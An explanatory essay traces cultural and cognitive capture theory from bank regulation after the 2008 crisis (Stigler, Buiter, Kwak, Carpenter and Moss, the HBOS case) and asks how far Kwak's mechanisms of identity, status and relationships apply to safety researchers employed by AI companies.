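# Cultural and cognitive capture: from bank regulators to safety researchers inside AI companies

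## How the 2008 crisis produced a theory of capture without bribery

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, by its own efforts, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Scholars long explained it by personal or institutional gain, such as campaign money for the politicians who oversee an agency, funds for the agency itself, or a better-paid industry job for the official. Capture through such gains is called material capture. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, several economists and lawyers argued that capture had also occurred because officials who oversaw the banks had come to see the world as bankers did, and that these officials had often served the banks in good faith.

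The economist Willem Buiter (2008), in *Central banks and financial crises*, called this "cognitive regulatory capture", or cognitive capture, in which officials absorb the aims and view of reality of those they oversee. The law professor James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, preferred the term cultural capture for industry influence that works through group identity, status and relationships. The same pressures could in principle act on people inside a company, including staff at AI companies who study the dangers of their employer's systems. But the theory grew out of bank regulation, and its terms make most sense in that context.

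### Capture as a purchase

The standard economic account of capture comes from *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can do things for a firm that no private party can, because it can compel people. Industries therefore ask it for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, rules that hamper rival products and legal backing to fix prices. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted one new major airline since its creation in 1938.

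In Stigler's account, industries give political parties the "votes and resources" they need in return for these favours. The trade works because a rule's gains go to a few firms while its costs are spread across millions of voters, who each have little reason to study it. He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where long railway journeys meant that trucks took less business from the railways. These factors and road quality accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

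This theory does not depend on what regulators believe. Stigler thought criticising the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railways was as pointless as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. Getting a different commission would require changing who supported it and what its members gained by their decisions.

Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, although readers have linked the two ever since. A ProMarket retrospective on the article's fiftieth anniversary put overclaiming first among its weaknesses. The problem is inferring that an industry bought a rule from the fact that it benefited. Almost any regulation benefits somebody, so a search for winners will nearly always find some.

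A stricter definition came from a political scientist and a historian of economic policy, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the volume that also contains Kwak's chapter. They speak of capture only where industry has consistently or repeatedly pushed regulation away from the public interest, and has done so by its own "intent and action". To show this, a scholar has to do three things:

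- state what the public interest was, in a form that others could prove wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest
- show that the industry worked for the change on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss accept that this high bar may cause scholars to miss real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the American case that comes closest to meeting it, and even there they call part of the proof elusive. The hardest part is defining the public interest. They leave open whether to measure it by what democratic majorities repeatedly ask for or by economic welfare. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that one could infer it from the statutes Congress has passed.

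They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains on balance. For example, capture is weak if banks persuade an agency to inspect them less often but the remaining inspections still prevent more harm than they cost. In the volume's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is far rarer. The distinction between them matters because Stigler's followers tended to treat any capture as a reason to abolish the regulation.

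The industries Stigler described mostly wanted more regulation, of the kind that keeps competitors out, whereas banks before 2008 mostly wanted less. Carpenter and Moss call the industry-driven weakening of rules or their enforcement "corrosive capture", and most accusations of capture about the crisis were of this type.

### Three decisions that favoured the banks

Kwak begins his chapter with a dispute over late fees. Barbara Smiley, a Californian, held two Citibank credit cards, and the bank charged her $15 for each month she paid late on one of them. In 1992 she sued on behalf of herself and other Californian cardholders, claiming that the fees broke California law. Citibank had based its credit card bank in South Dakota, where the fees were legal. An 1864 federal law lets a national bank charge "interest" at the rate its home state allows, even to customers in other states. The case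 therefore depended on whether a late fee counts as interest.

In March 1995, after a California court had dismissed Smiley's suit against Citibank but while the dispute was still unresolved, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main federal regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that treated late fees as interest. It adopted the rule in February 1996 and joined the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States and the Comptroller of the Currency*, which supported Citibank. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smiley v. Citibank (South Dakota), N.A.* (1996) lists briefs from 22 states and the District of Columbia supporting Smiley, and from 14 states and the American Bankers Association supporting the bank.

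The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Citibank. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if lawsuits, including this one, had prompted the rule. Smiley's lawyers had found a 1964 letter in which an earlier Comptroller said that late charges were not properly interest. The Court doubted that such an informal document could have set the agency's policy.

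The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, made a larger concession in 2004. Investment banks have to hold capital, which is money of their own that can absorb losses. The SEC let the largest of them use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they held for regulatory purposes, which let them borrow more. In exchange, the banks accepted new oversight by the SEC, but according to Kwak, the SEC hardly used these powers.

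Bear Stearns, one of the banks in the programme, nearly collapsed in March 2008, and the Federal Reserve lent $29 billion to support its rescue. That September the SEC's Office of Inspector General completed an audit, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). According to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*, the audit criticised the oversight as poor and the SEC shut the programme down. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work".

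The remaining case is the Federal Reserve (the Fed). Many American banking groups owned mortgage companies that were not themselves banks. During the housing boom, the Fed declined to examine these companies for breaches of consumer protection law. Kwak thinks this is hard to reconcile with the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994, because Congress wrote the act to cover certain types of mortgage, regardless of the type of lender.

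Regulators had been warned, but they rejected the case against the banks' position. When the OCC proposed in 2003 to shield national banks from more state laws, it received over 2,700 comment letters. Excluding form letters, the vast majority opposed the plan, including a majority in every category of respondent except a residual group from the banking industry. The OCC changed some details but kept the core of the plan. Kwak wanted to know how regulators could have been so wrong, and in a way that suited the firms they regulated.

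Material capture is the obvious answer, and Kwak does not dismiss it, since people moved freely between the agencies and the industry. But he doubts that the record as a whole meets the strict definition, which requires showing that the policies were against the public interest *as officials could have known it at the time*. A bad outcome is not enough to show this, because a sensible decision can still fail, as when an American football team rightly gambles on gaining the last yard and falls short. In theory, the crisis could have been bad luck that followed sensible policies, though Kwak is highly sceptical that it was.

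His other, stronger point is that many of the contested policies had respectable arguments behind them. If a bank cannot charge late payers for being late, it has to recover the cost through higher interest rates for everybody. Freeing banks from fifty different sets of state rules might make credit cheaper. Many serious people also believed that lightly regulated markets would direct capital to its best uses. The OCC may simply have thought it was reading the statute correctly. The unanimous ruling in *Smiley* gives that defence some support, though the justices decided only that the reading was reasonable, not whether it was good for cardholders.

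The defence fits some decisions better than others. The Fed's refusal to examine mortgage companies looks harder to defend than the OCC's position on late fees, given what Congress had written. Kwak also cites the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks and let one of them, IndyMac, backdate an injection of capital to make the bank look healthier than it was. It is hard to see how that served the public. But he resists a blanket verdict of capture on two decades of financial deregulation. If many of the officials were sincere, their beliefs needed explaining.

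### From cognitive capture to cultural capture

The suspicion that regulators come to think like the regulated is much older than the crisis. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would become more inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. Carpenter and Moss see the letter as an early hint of cultural capture. They also warn that scholars have quoted it as evidence for decades, although it records only what one interested observer expected.

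Buiter, then a professor at the London School of Economics and a former member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, gave the idea its modern name. In August 2008 he directly accused the Fed of this kind of capture at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, where the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City holds a yearly meeting of central bankers. According to Naked Capitalism's *Buiter Provokes Wrath at Jackson Hole* (2008), he had been making the charge for some time, but few had taken notice.

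Buiter's paper compared the Fed, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England over the first year of the crisis. He judged the Fed the worst of the three at keeping the economy stable and at avoiding future crises. Since August 2007 it had cut its main interest rate by 3.25 percentage points, including 0.75 points at an unscheduled meeting on 21 January 2008. He wrote that the only news that day was falling share prices and fear in the financial sector. He also objected to the terms of the Fed's emergency loans. Two of the new lending schemes let securities dealers pledge hard-to-sell assets at values supplied by the dealers' own clearing banks. The Fed had asked for little in return from shareholders, managers or creditors.

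Buiter thought the Fed had passed over better options each time because it "listens to Wall Street and believes what it hears". In his account, nobody had bought, blackmailed or bribed the Fed, but its officials had ended up "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the industry. He knew the standard explanation of capture, in which a few firms with much at stake organise better than a public whose members each have little to lose. He preferred an explanation from social psychology, about how small groups behave, but did not develop it.

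Buiter inferred what Fed officials believed from what the Fed did, and he admitted one difficulty with this. Falling share prices reduce spending and can signal a coming recession, so a central bank may cut rates when the market drops even if it cares nothing for shareholders. He answered that the cuts were bigger than such effects could justify. He also noted that the European Central Bank, which did not supervise banks, seemed less moved by their pleading. That comparison is shaky because the Fed has a legal duty to pursue maximum employment alongside stable prices, whereas the European Central Bank puts price stability first. This difference alone would be a reason to expect faster cuts from the Fed in a downturn.

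Later events also weakened Buiter's argument. He thought the Fed had overestimated how much shrinking banks would harm the wider economy. The revised version of his paper is dated 14 September 2008, the day before the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. After the deep recession that followed, the Fed's alarm looks less like a delusion it absorbed from bankers. His complaint about the generous terms of the loans holds up better, as does the concept of cognitive capture, which does not depend on whether he was right about interest rates.

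Buiter later explained this more plainly in the Atlanta Fed's *An interview with Willem Buiter, chief economist, Citigroup* (2013). He described a regulator who takes on the firms' views, fears and opinions through social and working contact, until the capacity for independent judgment "gets impaired". Buiter was by then working for Citigroup, one of the largest of those firms.

Others reached similar conclusions in the next two years, and Kwak collects their remarks. The economist Joseph Stiglitz told the *New York Times* in April 2009 that "mindsets can be shaped by people you associate with", so that officials come to equate the good of Wall Street with the good of America. In *13 Bankers* (2010), Simon Johnson and Kwak argued that the belief in unfettered finance had become a form of "cultural capital", an idea that people adopt partly for its prestige. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's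 Financial Services Authority, spoke of "cognitive capture" in a November 2010 interview with staff of the American commission investigating the crisis. He meant that regulators tended to solve problems together with a bank when they should have enforced the existing rules. Turner's testimony is perhaps the most telling because he led a regulator, but all of these remarks are informed opinion rather than measurement.

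Legal scholars had meanwhile been developing related ideas. Wendy Wagner's "information capture" occurs when interest groups flood an agency with complex material that it is legally required to consider. Jon Hanson and David Yosifon use "deep capture" to mean the power of interests to shape how people think, in society at large as well as in government. Steven Davidoff's "social capture" is the effect of regulators' social circles on their decisions.

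Kwak's chapter turned these scattered observations into a theory with working parts. He chose the word "cultural" because the influence operates through shared understandings that nobody states outright, and "capture" because it can lead to the same result as the traditional kind, namely regulation that serves the industry. He proposed three mechanisms:

- **Identity:** regulators are more likely to adopt the positions of people they see as part of their in-group, the people they regard as "us" in a given situation.
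- **Status:** regulators are more likely to adopt the positions of people they regard as their social, economic or intellectual superiors.
- **Relationships:** regulators are more likely to adopt the positions of people in their own social networks.

One encounter can involve all of these mechanisms. Kwak imagines an agency employee who meets a lawyer for a Wall Street bank. The two went to the same law school, the lawyer earns several times as much, and their children attend the same school. One mechanism can also operate without the others. An official who identifies strongly as a civil servant and distrusts private interests may still run into that lawyer at the school every week and prefer to stay on good terms.

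Kwak presents cultural capture as a second channel of influence that operates alongside material incentives and sometimes reinforces them. Officials who cannot easily compare expert arguments may rely on how much they trust the person making each one. Cultural influences also give officials honourable reasons for taking a position that happens to help their careers, and few people like to think of themselves as trading favours for a future job. Rules against bribery and similar exchanges therefore address only part of the problem.

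Kwak argues that cultural capture probably "lent a helping hand" to deregulation, but he denies that it was the sole or primary reason deregulation prevailed in Washington. Academic finance also seemed to justify free markets, conservative think tanks and media outlets promoted them, and from Ronald Reagan onward elected presidents appointed officials who had wanted looser rules long before they took office. People have always deferred to status and sided with their friends, so these habits cannot by themselves explain why deregulation advanced when it did. Kwak adds that changes in finance, such as its growing complexity, made these habits more influential. He concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome.

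The chapter is more cautious than the earlier book. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical review of the whole volume, Philip Wallach thinks that *13 Bankers* reads like a polemic and calls the chapter circumspect. He worries more about the political effect of calling an agency captured, which lets critics dismiss its defenders as tools of special interests, conscious or not, without showing what is wrong with its policy. The charge of cultural capture is especially open to this abuse because officials can't rebut it by showing that they are sincere.

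Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to cultural capture as to every other kind. They count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately brought it about for their own benefit. Kwak accepts that much of what interests him would fail this test. He uses "cultural capture" to mean a way that an industry gains influence, which is the more useful definition for studying how people form their opinions. Finding cultural capture in this sense at an agency does not by itself show that the agency's decisions were wrong.

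### The question it raises about AI safety insiders

An AI safety insider is someone an AI company employs to find, measure or reduce the dangers of its systems. Some test new models for dangerous abilities before release. Others look for ways to keep models under human control, or help write the company's rules on which risks are acceptable. Outsiders often rely on the judgment of these insiders, who see systems and test results that the public does not.

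Kwak wrote about government regulators, who owe a duty to the public even when the firms they oversee pay fees to their agency, as savings banks did to the Office of Thrift Supervision. He noted that his ideas could also apply elsewhere in government. Applying them to safety researchers inside AI companies is an inference, because these researchers work for the company whose systems are in question. But like bank regulators, they make technical judgments on which the evidence often leaves room for disagreement, and they assess the products of people they work beside, may admire and may consider friends. Such a researcher might conclude that a system is safe enough to release, or that the world is better off if a careful company builds it before a careless one does. The researcher may be right, and may be as sincere as the many bank regulators who believed in free financial markets. The theory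 of cultural capture still raises the question of how much of that conviction comes from the evidence and how much from the researcher's colleagues.

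## From bank regulators to company employees: what carries over

The public agencies Kwak wrote about hired and paid their own staff. An agency typically stations a group of its employees inside each of the largest banks, but the bank cannot promote, reassign or dismiss them. An AI company can do all three to its safety researchers. It also decides which researchers to hire, directs their work and controls who outside the company sees the results.

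This difference affects the theory's claim about failure much more than its account of psychology. Kwak drew the psychological mechanisms of identity, status and relationships largely from research on people with no connection to regulation, such as students and trainee officers in the Swiss army. These mechanisms should therefore apply to AI researchers about as well as to bank supervisors, the officials who monitor whether particular firms are sound and follow the rules. The claim about failure is that people with a duty to the public ended up serving an industry. It carries over only if a safety researcher also owes the public something.

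### Can agreement with an employer be capture?

There is a good case that the idea of capture cannot be applied to company employees. Companies want employees who share their outlook. Kwak cites the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, who argue that workers put in more effort when they see themselves as company insiders. Identifying with the bankers is therefore a problem in a bank supervisor but desirable, from the bank's point of view, in an employee. Capture as Carpenter and Moss define it also concerns regulation, and a safety researcher does not regulate anybody. On this view, a researcher who comes to share the company's opinion about a release is in the same position as an engineer at a car maker, and protecting the public is the government's job.

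One argument for applying the idea of capture to company safety researchers is that outsiders rely on their judgment. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of industry influence on American AI policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to private bodies that do regulatory work, such as auditors and standards-setters. They considered AI auditors vulnerable to cultural capture, partly because auditors speak at the same events as people from the industry. A company's own safety team is even closer to the industry than an auditor is. If a government leaves the testing of AI systems to the companies, that team does the work an inspector would otherwise do, and the public has the same reason to care about its independence.

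The companies' own promises help to decide between these positions. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees that could compromise broad benefit. A company that publishes this can hardly claim that its safety staff owe loyalty to the company alone. But the charter is too general to prove that a particular researcher has failed in this duty.

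Safety frameworks are companies' published rules on which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was an early example. Under such a framework, somebody has to judge whether a model has reached a danger threshold, and the company has said publicly that this judgment will affect what it does.

Some of these promises are firmer than others. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that outsiders checking whether a company follows its own framework may need a lot of time just to work out what parts of it mean. The paper suggests replacing optional clauses with "if-then commitments", in which a stated finding triggers a stated response.

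The wording affects whether outsiders can check for capture. Suppose a model crosses a threshold, and the researcher responsible decides, after weeks of discussion with colleagues, that the threshold was too strict. If the company had made an if-then commitment, outsiders could compare the new judgment with the published standard and ask why it changed, whereas an optional clause would give them nothing to compare it with. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that government regulators are more open to informal influence when they apply broad standards at their own discretion than when they apply fixed rules.

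Even a firm promise covers only part of what safety researchers do, and much of their work serves both the company and the public. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) compared the research that leading companies had published with the research they have incentives to do. It found no particular conflict between those incentives and "safety by design", which means building systems whose design itself provides some assurance of safety. A researcher in that field can agree with the employer about nearly everything without harming the public.

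Conflict is more likely where the research makes the product look bad. The paper speculates that companies might worry about publicity from using safety techniques that assume their own models have unwanted intentions. As a counterexample, it notes that researchers at Anthropic pioneered work on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give dangerous traits in order to study them, even though such work generally seems to run against AI companies' incentives.

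Whether the strict charge of capture carries over depends on the job. It makes sense, by analogy, for staff who apply a public commitment that outsiders could check, but little sense for a researcher who improves the product's reliability and happens to admire the company. Kwak's looser meaning, a channel through which an organisation influences what people believe, can cover both, but it doesn't imply that either has breached a duty.

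### The risk managers inside banks

Banks have long employed people to check on their colleagues. Risk managers estimate how much the bank could lose, and compliance officers check that it follows the rules. These employees are a closer match for safety researchers inside AI companies than regulators are, because they too judge the business that pays them.

The best-known British case is Paul Moore, the former head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, the bank that owned Halifax and Bank of Scotland. His job was to check whether the bank's executives complied with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator. According to *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations*, he reported to the chief financial officer, Mike Ellis.

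In a 2009 memo to a parliamentary committee, excerpted in Kamakura's *A case study in risk management failure*, Moore wrote that he had told the board the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. By his account, the chief financial officer kept the warning from being properly recorded in the minutes. The FSA and the chairman of the bank's audit committee told him he was doing a good job. The chief executive, James Crosby, then dismissed him.

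Crosby disputed this and presented the departure as a redundancy. Moore replied in The Herald's *HBOS whistleblower hits back Crosby claims* that the regulator required banks to have somebody in his role, so the role could not have become redundant. The Herald dates the departure to November 2004, while other reports give 2005. Crosby had meanwhile taken a post at the FSA, and he resigned from it in 2009 after Moore's allegations became public.

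HBOS ran short of cash in the crisis and on 1 October 2008 sought emergency help from the Bank of England. Two successors to the FSA, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, later investigated. Their report, *The failure of HBOS plc*, concluded that the board had failed to instil a culture that balanced risk and return, and that it lacked experience and knowledge of banking. These findings fit Moore's warnings well, but they do not establish why he lost his job.

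Moore's case is a poor example of *cultural capture* because he never came to share the executives' confidence. It is often told as a lesson about culture, and Moore himself told a later parliamentary commission that people who checked on others at HBOS met threatening behaviour, as City A.M.'s *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* reported. But if his account is right, he kept his own view and the bank removed him. This is attrition, which shifts the average opinion in the risk department without changing anyone's mind. A risk manager whom the executives had won over would have had nothing to tell Parliament, so whistleblower cases will always over-represent people who resisted cultural pressure.

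Moore also objected to the reporting lines, arguing that executives responsible for growth may not act properly on concerns that get in the way of it. His argument applies directly to any AI company where the safety team reports to the people who decide on product launches. But unlike a safety team that a company set up voluntarily, Moore had the backing of a public rule that required his job to exist.

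In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) examined whether independent risk managers make a difference in general, using the 74 largest publicly listed bank holding companies in the United States. They collected information by hand on how each company organised its risk management and combined it into an index of how strong and independent that function was. The index included details such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's.

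In a later version of the paper, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) reported that companies with a higher score before the crisis had lower tail risk (less exposure to rare but very large losses) during it. They also had fewer bad loans and better operating and stock market performance. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score was associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets afterward, controlling for other measured differences.

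This supports the idea that people on a company's payroll can restrain it, but it is weaker evidence that independence itself restrained the banks. A cautious board may be more likely both to appoint a powerful risk officer and to avoid bad loans, and statistical controls can only partly separate the two. The index also measures the risk managers' rank and organisation, not whether they thought for themselves. They may have held the same views as colleagues at weaker banks but had more power to act on them. A similar index for AI companies would record whether the head of safety can delay a release and whom they report to.

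### How writers on AI have used capture theory

Writers on AI have mostly applied capture theory to governments. According to Wei and colleagues, most AI commentators who discuss regulatory capture mean Stigler's version, in which established firms support strict rules to shut out competitors. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, uses a variant called "bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that supported laws against selling alcohol, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because they sold it illegally. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. From the left, *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) argues for an explicitly anti-capitalist AI policy to free governance from capture by capital.

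Wei and colleagues did the most to bring Kwak's mechanisms into the discussion. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

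Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Status, one of Kwak's three mechanisms, came up in 7. Some experts described elected officials who wanted to be close to a fashionable chief executive. Others described companies that promoted "builders" as the only people who really understood AI and implied that those who understood it were not afraid of it.

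Group identity, by contrast, had limited influence in the experts' view and worked mainly through party loyalty. None of them suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak thought financial regulators had identified with finance. This is probably not an oversight, because the interviewer had shown them a list of mechanisms. It may partly reflect the timing, since the United States, Britain and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI and regulators had not had long to grow close to the companies. The paper lists no known remedy for group identity and recommends more research.

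Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured. But they were giving their impressions, and the researchers chose them partly for convenience, so the counts show what a small group of informed observers worried about in early 2024, not how much influence each mechanism had.

The largest count comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from the researchers' own collection, and 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three global AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, between late 2023 and early 2025. The researchers found 249 instances, 170 of them in the Reuters articles. Eleven Reuters articles contained none.

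Each "instance" in the headline number is a label that two annotators agreed to attach to an article, and the labels include exaggerating what AI can do and complaining of unfair rules. Few of these would meet Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture. Choosing the labels also took a lot of judgment. Working separately, the two annotators chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and settled on a final set. Birhane and colleagues present the result as a map of industry tactics and state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

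The 27 mechanisms do not include shared identity or status. The closest is "government adopting industry framing", which resembles Buiter's cognitive capture but describes what officials say in public and does not explain how they came to believe it. The only mechanism that involves employees is retaliation against whistleblowers, which is again pressure on people who disagree.

A brief search found no work that applies Kwak's theory to the staff of AI companies, though some comes close. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes an "unquestionable" conflict of interest when AI developers assess the dangers of their own products, but that conflict concerns their livelihoods, which would be material capture. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* covers companies' incentives and choice of research topics, not how their researchers form opinions. What follows therefore extends the theory,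 using evidence mostly about people outside these companies.

### Kwak's five conditions inside an AI company

Kwak listed five conditions that should make cultural capture of regulators especially important in an industry: the regulators and the industry are similar; the industry has a social purpose that regulators can identify with; the industry has high status; many social ties connect the two sides; and the issues are technically complex, with it being unclear who benefits from each policy. For safety insiders, the two sides have to be the safety staff and the colleagues who build and sell the systems.

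Similarity is almost certainly stronger inside AI companies than in banking. Kwak inferred it in banking largely from the movement of people between agencies and industry, including 148 former employees of financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010. He suggested that regulators and bankers were often the same people at different stages of their careers. Inside an AI company, safety researchers and other staff are colleagues at the same stage, and many will have trained in the same technical subjects. This follows from how companies hire and organise people. It is less certain that these colleagues feel like one group. Safety researchers might see themselves as a separate profession with its own standards, just as some civil servants define themselves against the private interests they deal with.

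Social purpose probably has a stronger pull too, though it is harder to tell in which direction. Banks could claim that they made credit cheaper and helped capital reach its best uses, which is a respectable purpose but inspires few people. An AI company that declares a duty to humanity offers a much grander purpose, close to the reason a person worried about AI might enter the field. Kwak contrasted bank regulators, few of whom took the job to protect consumers, with the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, who often arrive with strong views about protecting the environment and keep them. Safety researchers may resemble the environmental officials. But polluters did not claim to share those officials' mission, so the officials never had to distinguish the two. When a company does claim to share a researcher's mission, the researcher can move from "I work on safety" to "the company's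 success is good for safety" without feeling any change of loyalty. The only evidence for this argument is company statements and Kwak's comparison, so it is plausible but not established.

Seven interviews counted by Wei and colleagues suggest that the AI industry's status impresses politicians, but safety researchers are in a different position. The rapid growth of pay in finance widened the status gap between bank regulators and the bankers they dealt with. A safety researcher is paid by the AI company and shares in its prestige, so the gap should be smaller than in banking. There may still be a wide gap between a junior evaluator and a celebrated scientist who runs the company's research, but the interviews concerned officials and don't show how researchers respond to such people. On present evidence, the status condition is weaker for insiders than for regulators if it means envy of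 a richer world, but its strength is unknown if it means deference to brilliant colleagues.

Social connections are probably closer than they were for most bank regulators, because safety researchers work every day with the people whose systems they assess. The difference is smaller for agency staff stationed inside large banks. Kwak also describes ties outside finance that may be closer than those between colleagues. An employee of the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, said that almost all of its inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, that they had grown up in the same towns, and that some had lifelong friends in the industry. In AI, the ties also extend beyond the companies, which matters because friends elsewhere might otherwise offer a different view. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues recalled asking a small group of strong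 critics of corporate influence at an academic conference on AI ethics how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A large percentage had. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a forum post, adds that AI expertise is concentrated in particular places, where officials and company staff are likely to meet socially. An anecdote and a forum post are weak evidence about the whole field, but the point about insiders hardly depends on them, since daily contact is part of the job.

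Both industries are technically complex, but the complexity affects company insiders differently. The bank regulators Kwak describes often could not follow the mathematics of the banks' risk models, so they relied on proxies for direct judgment, such as the academic standing of a theory's supporters. People outside AI companies are in much the same position. The experts in the 2024 interviews complained that companies withheld information about their training data, and that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Safety researchers inside the companies can read the code and run the tests themselves, so they should depend less on proxies than bank regulators did.

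Safety researchers inside AI companies face questions that no available test can settle, such as whether a model that behaves well under examination will still behave well when it is more capable, or whether the world is safer if their company leads the field. Access to the model does little to answer the second question. It is also unclear who gains and who loses from each choice, which meets Kwak's condition. Complexity is therefore a weaker source of capture than in banking when the question is what a system can do today, but at least as strong when the question is what the company should do about it.

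Kwak also thought that the importance of cultural capture might depend mainly on whether an industry can use material capture instead. Bribes would be the simplest and surest method if they were legal, and cultural influence matters more as the law restricts bribes and similar inducements. The law restricts employers very little in this respect. A company may openly pay its safety researchers, give them shares, promote those it trusts and move the others to different work. By Kwak's reasoning, an AI company needs cultural influence over its staff less than a bank needed it over its regulators, even though most of the conditions for such influence are at least as favourable.

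## Identification with the group one oversees

Kwak's identity mechanism relies on the influence of people's in-groups, which researchers have tested in students, soldiers and, more recently, working financial supervisors.

### How membership turns into leniency

The mechanism comes from social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in 1979. According to the theory, part of a person's sense of self comes from the groups they belong to. Chen and Li (2008), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, describe three components. People sort themselves and others into categories, such as Muslim, female or soldier. They identify with some of these categories, and they compare their own groups with others in a way that tends to favour their own.

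Everybody belongs to several groups, and the situation affects which one is salient, meaning on their mind and shaping what they do. In a 1999 experiment by Margaret Shih and two colleagues, Asian-American women filled in a questionnaire before taking a maths test. Those asked about their Asian identity scored highest, those given a neutral questionnaire came in between, and those asked about being female scored lowest, in line with the stereotypes about each group. The effect of such reminders is less dependable than this result suggests. Chen and Li note that economists have had mixed results when reminding people of their gender or ethnicity before a game played for money.

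The theory predicts that when people think of themselves as members of a group, they will trust its other members more and judge their mistakes more gently. A supervisor who is thinking as "someone from finance" will find a bank's explanation of a loss easier to believe, without deciding to favour the bank.

Kwak thinks identity can affect a regulator in two ways. First, the regulator may feel closer to one side of a dispute, for example to card issuers or their lobbyists rather than to cardholders. Second, the regulator's idea of the job can affect which arguments seem convincing. The argument that treating late fees as interest makes credit cheaper will appeal more to a regulator who sees the job as looking after efficient markets than to one who sees it as defending ordinary people against large companies, even if both want ordinary people to be better off.

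One of his anecdotes dates from 2010, when staff setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person said, and explained that they worked for the bank's existing regulator, which kept employees at the institution permanently. The remark is weak evidence that the person identified with the bank, since it may have meant little more than "I work in this building".

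Kwak's contrast between bank regulators and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also depends on identity. Scholars often cite the EPA as an agency that industry has not captured, and its recruits often arrive committed to its purpose. Before 2010 no federal banking agency had consumer protection as its main task, so people committed to protecting bank customers had little reason to join one. Some critics, however, say that environmental groups have captured the EPA instead. The legal scholars Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz, whom Kwak cites, think agency staff are moved less by ideology than by their careers, the quality of their work and professional norms. If they are right, arriving with strong convictions protects an official from capture less than Kwak's contrast implies.

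### Identity as a payoff

Economists usually explain a choice by what the chooser gets from it. Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, added a person's sense of self to the calculation. They wrote a person's utility, a measure of how good an outcome is from that person's own point of view, as

U = U(own actions, others' actions, identity)

The first two terms cover standard economics, in which people's actions determine the goods and services each of them gets. The third term is new. Identity in turn depends on

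- the social categories to which the person assigns themselves and others, and the status of those categories
- how closely the person's own characteristics match the ideal member of their category
- how far the person's actions, and other people's, fit the behaviour that the category prescribes.

People feel discomfort when they break a prescription and satisfaction when they follow one, even if nobody else punishes or rewards them. Akerlof and Kranton use this to explain why graduates donate to their own university rather than to the one that would make the best use of the money. Their model applies whether or not people are aware of such motives, so it can describe an official who sincerely believes that only the evidence counts. In the model, people also have some choice over the category they place themselves in, and others may profit from changing what a category prescribes, as with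 cigarette advertising.

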